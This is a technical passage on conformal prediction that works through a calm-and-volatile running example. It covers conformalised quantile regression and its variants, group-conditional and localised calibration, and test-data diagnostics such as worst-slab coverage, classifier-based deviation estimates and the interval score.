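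| Raw half-widths (calm, volatile) | Correction | Calm coverage | Volatile coverage | Mean width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2, 4.8 | None | 77% | 77% | 3.84 |
| | CQR | 92% | 82% | 4.94 |
| | CQR-r | 90% | 90% | 5.26 |
| 2, 8 | None | 95% | 95% | 6.40 |
| | CQR | 89% | 94% | 5.59 |
| | CQR-r | 90% | 90% | 5.26 |
| 1.2, 6.135 | None | 77% | 87% | 4.37 |
| | CQR | 90% | 90% | 5.26 |
| | CQR-r | 89% | 96% | 5.76 |

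When the model is off by the same absolute amount everywhere, CQR recovers the oracle interval but CQR-r doesn't. Neither correction is right in general, and the coverage guarantee can't be used to tell which kind of error a model has made.

Sesia and Candès compared the three methods on twelve real data sets, and CQR had the smallest mean width on all of them. CQR-r intervals were 1% to 15% wider, with a median of about 4%. On several data sets the differences in width were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Average coverage was close to 90% for every method, except on the small concrete data set, where all three covered about 88%.

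CQR's shorter intervals are not necessarily better. In the running example, they are also 6% shorter than CQR-r's (4.94 against 5.26), but this is because they are too short on volatile days, when they miss 18% of outcomes. The same effect could have occurred in Sesia and Candès's experiments. They tuned their quantile models so that the raw intervals covered only about 80% of outcomes, having noticed that this tends to make the final intervals shorter. Calibration then had to widen the raw intervals, as it does for the model that covers 77%.

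Romano and colleagues similarly recommend choosing the quantile levels by cross-validation on the training set to minimise the average interval length. This preserves the marginal guarantee. They also noticed that the levels chosen for CQR tend to be below the nominal one.

The running example suggests why. Among models with half-widths proportional to the true spread, the one that leads to the shortest CQR intervals on average has half-widths of 0.73 standard deviations, which cover only 53% of outcomes. CQR then adds q = 1.23 to each side, giving intervals of ±1.96 on calm days and ±4.14 on volatile ones. These are the shortest intervals with 90% marginal coverage from the previous section, which cover 95% of outcomes on calm days and 70% on volatile ones. Tuning CQR for average length can therefore undo much of the conditional coverage that quantile regression was meant to provide.

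The tables in Sesia and Candès' comparison give coverage only as an average over all test cases, so it is unclear how much of CQR's advantage comes from this. Some of the advantage may be real, because quantile models in practice may make errors that are closer to a constant than to a proportion of the width, and dividing by an estimated width adds the noise in that estimate to the score. In CQR-m, the divisor is almost zero when the estimated median is very close to one of the estimated quantiles, and the resulting intervals can be extremely wide.

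The guarantee also depends on the software implementing the algorithm correctly. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen packages for conformal prediction and found that one, TorchCP, multiplied the correction in its version of CQR-r by a number that was still zero. It returned practically the raw quantile intervals, which covered 58% of outcomes at a 90% target, while ordinary CQR covered 90% in the same test.

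### Calibrating each end separately

CQR's single threshold controls the total number of misses but not how they split between the two ends of the interval. Suppose a model's interval on calm days is the right length but half a unit too high, running from −1.145 to 2.145. Calibrating on calm days alone gives q = 0.19. About 9% of outcomes then fall below the adjusted interval and 1% above it. The split matters to a grid operator who worries much more about demand exceeding the forecast than falling below it.

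Romano and colleagues also give a two-sided version, which calibrates the lower end with the scores l(X_i) − Y_i and the upper end with the scores Y_i − u(X_i). Each end has its own permitted miss rate. Setting both rates to 5% gives a stronger guarantee than the single threshold, with at most 5% of outcomes below the interval and at most 5% above it. However, a finite 90% interval then needs at least 19 calibration cases, compared with 9 for the single threshold.

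In the shifted-model example, the two-sided version recovers ±1.645 and is shorter, with length 3.29 against 3.68. On the eleven real data sets it was longer, with mean length rising from 1.40 to 1.58 for neural networks, at about the same coverage, and from 1.41 to 1.57 for forests.

Skewed outcomes are a likely reason. Several of the data sets record quantities with a long upper tail, such as medical spending or numbers of comments. Covering an outcome takes the most width in that tail. A single threshold can leave most of its misses there, while the two-sided version can miss at most 5% of outcomes on that side. The two-sided version makes the networks' intervals 13% longer, but it guarantees a limit on misses at each end. That guarantee is worth the extra length only if the two kinds of miss have different consequences.

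### When CQR approaches the oracle

Sesia and Candès proved that CQR, CQR-r and CQR-m all converge to the oracle interval as the training and calibration sets grow, under three conditions:

- The cases are independent draws from one distribution.
- The scores have a probability density that stays above some positive number near zero.
- The estimated quantiles converge to the true ones, in the sense that their mean squared error over new inputs shrinks to zero with high probability.

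If the estimated quantiles are nearly right, about 90% of the scores are below zero, so q, the 90% quantile of the scores, is close to zero and calibration hardly changes the interval. The condition on the density rules out a gap in the scores around zero. With such a gap, a tiny error in the estimated quantiles could change q a lot. Under these conditions, the total length of the parts where the CQR interval and the oracle interval differ shrinks to zero, so conditional coverage approaches 90% at nearly all inputs.

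A similar result holds for split conformal prediction with absolute residuals only when the noise distribution is the same at every input. CQR doesn't need that, but it needs a much better model. The third condition is the hardest to meet, and no amount of calibration data can replace it. For the model with half-widths of 1.2 standard deviations, CQR's coverage would be 92% and 82% even with an unlimited calibration set.

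Sesia and Candès checked the result with simulated data in which only five of 100 input variables affected the outcome. The oracle intervals had a mean width of 8.91. The intervals from all three methods approached that width as the sample size grew, and CQR's were usually the narrowest.

Yao and colleagues' bound on the speed of convergence assumes linear quantiles. To isolate the effect of calibration, they gave CQR the true quantile functions. The remaining error in width came only from the calibration set and shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the set's size. This error is also modest in the running example. With exact quantiles and 99 calibration cases, q has a standard deviation of about 0.17, compared with about 0.7 for the threshold of the constant-width rule, which depends on a few large changes on volatile days.

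Estimating the quantiles is the hardest part, so it makes sense to use most of the data for it. Sesia and Candès tried training on 10% to 98% of the data and recommend between 70% and 90%. Below that range, the quantile estimates were poor and the intervals adapted less. Close to 100%, so few calibration cases remained that coverage varied widely from one split to the next. The near-equal split that Yao and colleagues suggest comes from an upper bound that ignores constants, so these experiments are probably the better guide for a flexible model with many inputs.

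Gibbs and colleagues avoid holding out data, because the loss can be considerable when there are many variables and few cases. They choose the additive correction by leave-one-out cross-validation, which checks whether each case would have been covered by a model fitted to all the others. They show that this takes only one fit, rather than one per case. In their simulations, the correction alone could not restore coverage once there were about 0.3 variables per case, so they also added a penalty on large coefficients. Coverage was then accurate in every setting they tried. Their theory applies only to large samples from a linear model with normally distributed inputs, whereas CQR's guarantee requires none of these conditions.

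### What CQR leaves wide

The quality of the quantile model has a large effect on width. Manokhin ran CQR with five quantile models on one real and three simulated data sets, and coverage was between 89.4% and 90.5% every time. On Californian house prices, the mean width ranged from 1.36 for two models based on boosting (which adds many small decision trees one after another) to 1.87 for one of the quantile forests. The forest's intervals were 38% wider, which could not be seen from their coverage. The ranking also depends on the amount of data. A forest did better than boosting in a test with only 221 training cases.

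CQR intervals can be longer than necessary even when the quantile model is accurate. CQR aims at the 5% and 95% quantiles, and for a skewed outcome the interval between them is not the shortest one with 90% coverage. Manokhin measured the difference in length on simulated outcomes that had a long upper tail and a spread that grew with the input. All the methods had 20,000 calibration cases and started from the same grid of predicted quantiles, which were close to the true ones. The mean length was 5.59 for CQR and 4.95 to 5.18 for three alternatives, and coverage was about 90% for all of them.

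Two of the alternatives, conformal interquantile regression (5.18) and a refined version of it (5.02), use the grid to cut the range of outcomes into strips that each hold 1% of the predicted probability. Strips are narrow where outcomes are dense. The method starts from the narrowest strip and keeps adding the narrower of its two neighbours until the window is large enough, so the window settles around the peak of the distribution instead of leaving out 5% on each side.

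Most of CQR's extra length in this test was unavoidable for a method that aims at the 5% and 95% quantiles. For this distribution, the true quantiles are 5.49 apart on average, so even a perfect quantile model would have given intervals of that average length. The shortest intervals with 90% coverage at every input average 4.81.

The third alternative, conformal thresholded intervals, produced the shortest sets, at 4.95. It keeps every strip narrower than a single cut-off, which amounts to using the same density cut-off for all inputs. As in the calm and volatile regimes, a common cut-off shortens the sets by covering less where the outcome is more spread out, so the 4.95 is not directly comparable with the other figures.

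CQR does not lengthen intervals when the outcome is symmetric with one peak. In a repeat of the test with 500 calibration cases and a normal outcome, its intervals were the shortest, at 4.23 compared with 4.26 to 4.35 for the other methods. With two separate peaks, CQR intervals averaged 7.00 and interquantile regression intervals 7.60, while thresholded intervals, which can leave out the gap between the peaks, averaged 4.85.

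## Coverage for chosen groups of inputs, and what it costs in width

Conformalised quantile regression adapts the width of an interval to the input, but its coverage at a particular input still depends on the quality of the quantile model. A forecaster can get a firmer guarantee by naming groups of inputs in advance, such as calm and volatile days, and requiring the interval to contain the outcome with 90% probability, averaged over the inputs in each group. This is called group-conditional coverage. Small groups have few calibration cases, which makes their intervals erratic or very wide.

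### Separate calibration in each group

When the groups do not overlap and together contain every input, the forecaster can calibrate separately in each one. Vovk and his co-workers introduced this method in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. The rank argument applies within each group, so the coverage bounds for split conformal prediction hold there, with n replaced by m, the number of calibration cases in the group.

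In the two-regime example, calibrating each regime separately with plenty of data gives the oracle intervals, which are narrower on average than those from a single threshold. The stronger guarantee therefore does not increase the average width, because the two regimes account for all the variation in the spread.

With less data, the threshold for volatile days depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the calibration set:

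| Volatile calibration cases | Score used as threshold | Half-width, middle 80% of calibration sets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | largest | 4.8 to 10.1 |
| 19 | 18th smallest | 5.2 to 8.8 |
| 99 | 90th smallest | 5.9 to 7.4 |

With fewer than nine volatile cases, the interval is infinite. If the forecaster has 50 calibration cases in total, this has a 31% chance of happening. Infinite intervals become more common with more groups for the same amount of data. With 1,000 calibration cases and 100 equally likely groups, each group has ten cases on average, and about a third have too few for a finite interval.

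Small groups can also have coverage above the nominal level, by up to 1/(m + 1) for a group with m calibration cases. In *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026), the smallest group has 32 calibration cases and the largest 355, so the excess can be as high as 3 percentage points in the smallest group but only 0.3 in the largest.

*Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) reports an extreme case in which predictions are sets of labels. At a sample size of 200, calibrating separately for every combination of sensitive attributes always gave one group sets of six labels, with 100% coverage. Marginal calibration gave that group sets of 3.15 labels on average, with 94.6% coverage.

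The groups can also depend on the outcome. For example, a hospital might want 90% coverage among patients who turn out to be ill. Angelopoulos and colleagues handle this by assuming each candidate outcome in turn and comparing its score only with the scores of calibration cases in the group the new case would then belong to. The score for "ill" is compared with the scores of past patients who were ill, and the score for "healthy" with the scores of those who were healthy.

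### Overlapping groups and the largest threshold

Groups often overlap, as women and people over 65 do. The forecaster could calibrate each combination of groups separately, but ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations.

An alternative is to calibrate each original group and give each case the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) compares the two approaches on simulated data where each outcome consists of three yes-or-no labels, giving eight possible outcomes. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, calibrating the eight cells separately gave sets of 6.30 outcomes on average, and 47.8% of the cells got the maximum threshold, which excludes nothing. Using the largest threshold over four groups reduced the average to 4.59, and only 0.1% of the groups got the maximum threshold.

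Barber and colleagues apply the largest-threshold rule to any class of groups, counting only groups with a probability of at least δ. Each of these groups has coverage of at least 1 − α, because its intervals are at least as wide as the group would need on its own.

The largest-threshold rule can make intervals much wider than necessary. In the two-regime example, suppose the class contains every range of X with probability at least 0.2. A volatile day then gets ±6.58, from the range 0.8 to 1. A calm day at X = 0.5 gets ±4.60, because it belongs to the range 0.5 to 1, where 40% of days are volatile. The mean width is 9.5, and all the excess over the oracle falls on calm days. The oracle intervals meet the same coverage requirement, so the excess comes from the rule.

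Barber and colleagues measure how rich a class of groups is by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. Ranges on a line have VC dimension 2, because a range can contain both, neither, or either one of two points, but no range can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For balls, meaning all inputs within some distance of a centre, the VC dimension is one more than the number of input variables.

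Suppose the groups can pick out every subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, where n is the number of past cases. Then any method that guarantees coverage in these groups for all exchangeable data has the same lower bound on width as for arbitrary groups. The proof for arbitrary groups used a very long list of cases, but 2n + 2 cases are enough here.

If the VC dimension is instead well below δn/log²(n), where n is now the number of calibration cases, the largest-threshold intervals are close to what the rule would give with unlimited data. For δ = 0.1, this limit is only about 2 with 1,000 calibration cases and about 75 with 100,000. These figures are rough because the theorem contains an unspecified constant, but they suggest the theory requires a lot of data even for simple classes. Finding the largest threshold can also be computationally hard when the class is large.

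### Coverage under a family of reweightings

*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, by Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Emmanuel Candès, avoids the waste by fitting the thresholds for all the groups together. Conditional coverage, as noted earlier, amounts to correct coverage under every weighting of the inputs. Written as an equation, the requirement is that, for every function f of the input,

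E[ f(X_{n+1}) × (1{Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1})} − (1 − α)) ] = 0

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the interval contains the outcome and 0 otherwise, and f gives some inputs more weight than others. If f is 1 on volatile days and 0 on calm ones, the condition requires 90% coverage on volatile days. The constant interval ±2.82 fails it, because the average is 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.90) = −0.076.

The forecaster chooses a class of functions and requires the condition only for functions in that class. The simplest classes consist of all weighted sums of d basis functions. To cover a list of groups, the forecaster uses one basis function per group, which equals 1 inside the group and 0 outside. The groups may overlap.

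The threshold is then a function of the input from the same class. For a new input x, the method works as follows:

1. Take a candidate value y for the outcome and compute its score S.
2. Find the threshold function g in the class that minimises the average pinball loss at level 1 − α over the n calibration scores and S together.
3. Keep y in the prediction set if S ≤ g(x).

If the class contains only constants, g is a quantile of the n + 1 scores and the method reduces to split conformal prediction.

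The coverage guarantee comes from the minimisation in step 2. At the minimum, changing the threshold by a tiny multiple of f leaves the pinball loss unchanged. By the same calculation that showed the loss to be lowest at the quantile, this means that

the sum over all n + 1 cases of f(X_i) × (1{case i is covered} − (1 − α)) = 0

The new case enters the regression in the same way as the others, so the expected value of its term is also zero. This is the required condition, apart from a complication with scores exactly on the threshold.

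Including the new case in the regression is important. Jung and colleagues had earlier fitted the same kind of regression to the calibration scores alone. In simulations by Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, that version covered noticeably less than 90% of outcomes even with 10 or 20 calibration cases for every basis function, while their own method, which includes the new case, stayed close to the target. If the method keeps one score, it also keeps every lower score, so a computer can find the cut-off with a few fits instead of slowly trying every value of y.

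The choice of class strongly affects coverage at particular inputs. Suppose the forecaster in the two-regime example chooses straight lines, a + bx, instead of groups. With unlimited data, the half-width rises from about 0.9 at X = 0 to about 5.1 at X = 1. The average miss rate is exactly 10%, whether inputs are weighted equally, in proportion to X, or in proportion to 1 − X. But coverage is only 75% on volatile days and 62% at X = 0, because a straight line cannot match a jump in the spread.

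### How far coverage can exceed the target

A quantile regression with d coefficients typically passes exactly through d of the scores, and the method counts those cases as covered. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so it is one of them with a probability of about d/(n + 1). Dividing by the probability of a group gives the largest possible effect on coverage within it. For a list of groups 𝒢 and continuous scores, coverage in each group G satisfies

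1 − α ≤ P(Y_{n+1} ∈ C(X_{n+1}) | X_{n+1} ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢| / ((n + 1) P(X ∈ G))

where |𝒢| is the number of groups. With ten groups of probability 0.1 and n = 1,000, the extra term is 10/(1,001 × 0.1), or about 0.1. Coverage in each group is therefore between 90% and 99.99%, so the upper limit is almost no limit at all. Reducing the extra term to one percentage point would take about 10,000 calibration cases.

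The bound is loose when the groups do not overlap. If they are ten equal ranges of X, for example, the regression passes through one score in each range and gives the same thresholds as separate calibration. Each range has about 100 calibration cases, so coverage exceeds 90% by at most about one percentage point. The general bound is ten times larger because it covers the case where all ten exactly fitted scores fall in the same group.

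Covering overlapping groups can add no width. Joining neighbouring tenths of X gives 55 ranges, counting the tenths themselves, and the basis function for each range is a sum of basis functions for the tenths. Adding the ranges to the list leaves the thresholds unchanged, so the method covers all 55 ranges with the same intervals it uses for the ten tenths. In the two-regime example, one of the boundaries between tenths falls at 0.8, so with enough data the intervals approach the oracle's mean width of 5.26.

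Small groups lead to wider intervals whichever method the forecaster uses. With 100 groups of probability 0.01 and n = 1,000, the extra term in the coverage bound is about 10, which makes the bound meaningless because coverage cannot exceed 1. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) has the same factor of one over the group's probability in its bound on coverage within groups. A randomised version of the method in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* gives exactly 90% coverage in every group by dropping some borderline values at random.

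### Crime rates in US communities

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès tested their method by predicting violent crime rates from a community's population, unemployment, income, age profile and racial make-up. They fitted a linear regression on 650 communities, calibrated with absolute residuals on another 650, tested on 694, and averaged the results over 200 random splits. Their class of functions contained a constant, the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents, and smooth functions of all the inputs, whose size was penalized.

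The new method had about 90% coverage for the whole population and when communities were weighted by any of the four percentages. Split conformal prediction reached 90% only for the whole population. The new method also had better coverage in communities where a racial group's share was in the top half, top 30% or top 10%, although these groups weren't in the class. With five unpenalised basis functions and 650 calibration cases, the exactly fitted scores changed coverage by only about half a percentage point.

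The penalty is necessary because a regression with more coefficients than cases can pass through every score, which makes every interval infinite. With the penalty, coverage under the penalised weightings is no longer exactly 90%, but the forecaster can estimate the size of the error from the fitted threshold. In the crime data, estimated coverage was too low in communities with older residents and too high in those with high incomes. The estimates were close to the observed coverage at the two points checked. Each check gave weight to a broad neighbourhood, equivalent to about 275 of the 694 test communities, so it provides little evidence about coverage in a single community.

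When the class contained linear functions of all the inputs, the intervals were about as long as those from conformalised quantile regression and shorter than split conformal intervals around the linear regression. But in Zhang and Candès's test on the same data, which used 99 inputs, the method was one of the two that produced longer intervals than split conformal prediction. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès also simulated an outcome unrelated to any of the inputs. The intervals grew longer as they added inputs to the class, purely because of overfitting.

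### Giving more weight to nearby cases

A forecaster who doesn't want to name groups can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. In localised conformal prediction, which Leying Guan developed, a calibration case's weight falls with the distance between its input and the new one, and a bandwidth sets how quickly. The threshold is a weighted quantile of the scores. The new case also receives a weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinite.

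Weights centred on the new case break the symmetry behind the rank argument, because the new case is always closest to itself. Guan's method restores marginal coverage by adjusting the quantile level. Rohan Hore and Rina Foygel Barber instead draw a random point near the new input and centre the weights there. Any of the n + 1 cases could have produced that point, with probability proportional to its weight, so a weighted version of the rank argument works without adjusting the level. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) treats both methods as weighted quantiles and gives a general condition on the weights that preserves marginal coverage.

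At α = 0.1, the randomised method gives an infinite interval whenever the new case has more than 10% of the total weight. A narrow bandwidth makes this likely, especially with many inputs. If ten inputs are independent and uniform, a cube that contains 1% of the cases must span 63% of the range of each input, so it is hardly local.

Zhang and Candès found both problems with the randomised method. On data about the popularity of news articles, with 30 inputs, it gave much wider intervals than the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, with similar coverage in the worst group. In a simulation where only one of six inputs affected the outcome, the randomised method's coverage fell below 90% for some values of that input, probably because it matched cases on all six. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, with a linear threshold, also fell short at the extremes. Zhang and Candès's own method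 stayed close to 90%.

*Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) compared methods on four overlapping groups with complicated boundaries. The method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès had accurate coverage in the groups, while the randomised local method and split conformal prediction were less accurate. The comparison favours the method of Gibbs, Cherian and Candès because its class contained the exact groups used in the test.

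### Controlling the average size of the errors

Lee and Ren allow coverage to vary between inputs but limit how unevenly the misses can fall. They draw weightings of the inputs at random, for example ones concentrated around a random point, and write ᾱ(f) for the miss rate under weighting f. Their L^k guarantee is

(average of ᾱ(f)^k over the random weightings)^(1/k) ≤ α

For weightings centred on typical inputs, setting k = 1 gives essentially marginal coverage. Larger values of k penalise high miss rates more heavily, and as k grows the guarantee approaches a miss rate of at most α under every weighting. With α = 0.1, at most a quarter of weightings can have a miss rate of 20% or more when k = 2, and at most an eighth when k = 3.

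Their algorithm for k = 2 uses the fact that two independent cases are both missed with probability equal to the square of the miss rate. It draws a random weight for each pair of calibration cases, then chooses the smallest threshold for which the weighted share of pairs with two misses, plus a small correction, is at most α².

In the two-regime example, suppose that each weighting falls within a single regime and the score is the absolute residual. With unlimited data, the results are:

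| k | Half-width | Volatile coverage | Mean width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.82 | 52% | 5.6 |
| 2 | 4.87 | 78% | 9.7 |
| 3 | 5.48 | 83% | 11.0 |
| Limit as k grows | 6.58 | 90% | 13.2 |

The method uses one threshold for all inputs, so it can raise coverage on volatile days only by widening the intervals on calm days too. Lee and Ren simulated almost the same situation, with a standard deviation of 1 for four-fifths of the inputs and 5 for the rest. With absolute residuals, their method lowered the miss rate for most inputs by widening the intervals. When the score came from quantile regression, the intervals were similar to those from split conformal prediction, which already had fairly even coverage. How much the guarantee widens the intervals therefore depends mostly on the score.

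Higher values of k also need far more data. Even with equal weights, a finite threshold at α = 0.1 requires about 200 calibration cases for k = 2, 3,000 for k = 3 and 500,000 for k = 5. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2.

### Who chooses the groups

Group guarantees make most sense when the forecaster knows where the spread changes, or has a duty to serve particular groups equally well. If there are only a few groups, each with a hundred or more calibration cases, the extra width is small and the guarantee is exact. But someone has to choose the groups, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody chose. Barber and colleagues say it is an open question which classes are most meaningful.

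Calibrating a group separately can also lower coverage for a minority within it. Zhang and Candès predicted people's use of medical services from US survey data and calibrated men and women separately. Among women whose other characteristics were more typical of men, coverage was lower than with a single calibration for everyone. People with those characteristics make up a smaller share of women than of the whole population, so they have less influence on the women's threshold than on a single threshold for everyone.

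Sometimes the forecaster doesn't know which group a new case belongs to. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows fractional membership, such as a 70% probability of belonging to a group. Similarly, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès trained a model to predict which experiment a microscope image of cells came from, and used its probabilities as basis functions. Coverage was close to 90% across experiments and cell types, whereas with split conformal prediction it varied widely.

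Another option is to use the data to help choose the groups, as in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*. In the example with 200 cases, this method's prediction sets averaged 3.15 labels, the same as with marginal calibration.

Equal coverage may also be the wrong goal. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports trials in which people made decisions with the help of prediction sets. Equalising coverage between groups increased the disparity in how much the sets helped them. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) discusses a proposed alternative, equalising the size of the sets, which correlated better with reduced disparity. Those results are for sets of labels and may not carry over to numerical intervals. In the two-regime example, using equal widths of ±2.82 every day would leave almost half of the outcomes on volatile days uncovered.

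Finally, the number of possible groups grows with the number of inputs. In *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction*, van der Laan and Alaa (2024) call this a curse of dimensionality and argue that intervals with meaningful guarantees across many inputs may be too wide to guide decisions. They propose 90% coverage among cases with the same point forecast, which is a single number however many inputs there are. This works well when the spread depends on the forecast, as it might if higher house prices are harder to predict. It does not help in the two-regime example, where the forecast is 0 every day, so all days form a single group.

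## Measuring conditional coverage and width on test data

A group guarantee applies only to the groups the forecaster named. To find out how the intervals perform outside those groups, the forecaster has to test them on cases not used for fitting or calibration. Marginal coverage is easy to check because it is the share of test outcomes inside their intervals. With 1,000 test cases and true coverage of 90%, that share has a standard error of just under one percentage point.

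Coverage at a single input is much harder to check than marginal coverage. A continuous input usually occurs only once in the test data, and one outcome falling inside or outside its interval can't distinguish 90% coverage from 50%. Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi (2020), in *Knowing what you know*, note that researchers can compute each case's conditional coverage only in simulations. Every diagnostic for real data therefore pools different inputs.

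### Coverage by group

The simplest way to check conditional coverage is to group test cases by a feature and compute coverage in each group. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, call this feature-stratified coverage and suggest dividing a continuous feature into bins.

Coverage estimates from small bins are noisy. If true coverage is 90%, the observed coverage of 50 cases has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or 4.2 points, so results between 82% and 98% are not surprising. Reducing the standard error to one point takes 900 cases. Wider bins are less noisy but can hide differences in coverage within them. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) recommends hundreds of cases in each group.

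Summary figures need a baseline that allows for this noise. Suppose a forecaster sorts 1,000 test cases into 20 bins of 50, and the intervals have exactly 90% coverage at every input. The worst bin's observed coverage will still be about 81% on average, and the mean absolute gap between a bin's observed coverage and 90% will be about 3.3 percentage points.

### Coverage by interval width

The forecaster can also group cases by the width of their intervals, which works with any number of inputs. *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out that if conditional coverage holds, coverage is correct at every set size. It applied this check to an earlier method for labelling images and found 97% coverage instead of the intended 90% for sets of more than 100 labels.

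Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, propose two metrics that measure the dependence between an interval's width and whether it misses the true outcome. If the endpoints are the true conditional quantiles, width and misses are independent.

In the two-regime example, the shortest rule with 90% marginal coverage misses 5% of outcomes on calm days and 30% on volatile days, when its intervals are wider. The correlation between width and misses is 0.33, compared with zero for the oracle. The constant-width rule covers only 52% of outcomes on volatile days, but it passes this check because all its intervals have the same width.

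### The worst slab

Worst-slab coverage, which Cauchois and colleagues introduced, searches for the part of the input space with the lowest coverage. A slab is the set of inputs for which some weighted sum of the features lies between two limits:

a ≤ v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d ≤ b

The search tries many sets of weights v (1,000 random ones in their experiments) and all limits that leave at least a chosen fraction of cases in the slab. With a single input, a slab is a range of that input's values. If the minimum fraction is 20%, the worst slab for the constant-width rule is the volatile regime, where coverage is 52%.

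The search also picks out slabs where the intervals missed often by chance, so the lowest coverage it finds is biased downwards. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, reduce this bias by finding the slab on one part of the test data, for example a quarter, and measuring its coverage on the rest. Intervals with conditional coverage should then have 90% coverage on whichever slab the search found. They warn that a good result doesn't prove conditional coverage, since coverage may fail in regions that aren't slabs.

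### Predicting the misses

Two recent papers train a classifier to predict from the input whether the interval will contain the outcome. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that, if conditional coverage holds at 90%, no classifier can do better on average than always predicting a 90% chance of coverage, because nothing in the input helps to predict a miss. A classifier that does better on new cases is evidence that conditional coverage fails.

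Their recommended measure uses only whether the classifier's prediction is above or below 90%. If the prediction is above 90%, a covered case adds 0.1 and a missed case adds −0.9. If it is below 90%, the signs are reversed. The average over all test cases estimates the mean absolute difference between conditional coverage and 90%. Cross-validation ensures that the classifier never scores a case it trained on.

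In the running example, a classifier that knows the regimes would put coverage under the constant-width rule above 90% on calm days and below 90% on volatile days. The measure would then be 0.8 × 0.095 + 0.2 × 0.381, or about 15 points. It would be 8 points for the shortest rule and zero for the oracle. A weaker classifier puts some cases on the wrong side of 90%, which lowers the measure, so on average the measure can't exceed the true deviation.

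Braun and colleagues compared diagnostics on simulated data with eight inputs, of which only the first affected the spread of the outcome. They tested constant-width conformal intervals and the oracle intervals on 1,500 cases:

| Diagnostic | Constant width | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True mean deviation from 90% | 9.8 points | 0 |
| Classifier-based estimate | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |
| Mean gap across clusters of similar inputs | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
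| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Coverage in the worst slab | 74% | 79% |

The clusters mixed cases with different values of the one input that mattered, so the failure was not visible in them. Their mean gap is roughly what noise alone would produce in groups of 300. Judged by worst-slab coverage, the oracle appeared to fail seriously when it had not, and Braun and colleagues' formula for this metric uses the same data to find the slab and to score it.

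On eight real data sets, gradient-boosted trees recovered about twice as much deviation as the clustering approach. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast version of boosted trees, as the default classifier.

In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train a classifier, but they use it to estimate coverage at each input. They average the absolute differences between these estimates and the nominal level, and split the result into undercoverage and overcoverage. If marginal coverage is exactly 90%, the two parts are equal (7.6 points each for the constant-width rule), so the split by itself adds little. The share of cases with undercoverage (20% here) and their average shortfall (38 points) are more useful than the split.

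This index depends more on the classifier than Braun and colleagues' measure does. Zhou and colleagues average the estimates over the same cases that trained the classifier, so noise in the estimates can look like uneven coverage. Their experiments suggest that ordinary regression problems need at least about 800 cases. Logistic regression worked badly as the classifier when the pattern of coverage was complicated.

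The estimates can still help find where a method fails. Zhou and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals with constant-width intervals, whose marginal coverage was close to 90%. The classifier showed undercoverage during the commuting peaks. Scaling the residuals by an estimate of local variability reduced this undercoverage, and conformalised quantile regression (CQR) had the most even coverage across the day.

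No diagnostic can certify conditional coverage, because a failure confined to a tiny region of inputs will usually not show up in the test data. No method can guarantee conditional coverage for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that learning the coverage at every input can be as hard as learning the full distribution of the outcome.

### The interval score

Coverage diagnostics don't measure whether the intervals are usefully narrow. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, combines width and misses in one number. (It evaluates finished intervals, unlike a conformity score, which sets their size.) For an interval from l to u and an outcome y, the score is

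(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearest endpoint, if y is outside the interval)

A lower interval score is better. At α = 0.1, each unit of distance between the outcome and the interval adds 20 to the score. An interval of 28 to 34 gigawatts scores 6, its width, if demand is 33, and 6 + 20 = 26 if demand is 35.

The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for the two endpoints, at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. The true conditional quantiles minimise the expected pinball losses, so they also minimise the expected interval score. Raising the upper end, for example, lowers the expected score only while more than α/2 of outcomes lie above it. Because this holds at each input, the oracle interval has the lowest average score over all inputs.

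*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that the interval score is essentially the only score of this kind that treats misses above and below the interval alike and doesn't change when forecasts and outcomes both shift by the same amount.

In the running example, the expected score has a simple formula. If the outcome is normal with standard deviation σ and the interval is ±cσ, the expected score at α = 0.1 is

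σ × [2c + 40 × (φ(c) − c(1 − Φ(c)))]

The first term is the width. The expression in round brackets is the average distance by which a standard normal variable exceeds c, counting zero when it doesn't. It is multiplied by 20 for the penalty and by 2 for the two ends. The three rules derived earlier then score as follows:

| Rule | Score on calm days | Score on volatile days | Mean width | Mean penalty | Mean score |
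| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | 4.1 | 16.5 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Shortest with 90% overall | 4.3 | 20.7 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Constant width | 5.7 | 28.3 | 5.6 | 4.6 | 10.2 |

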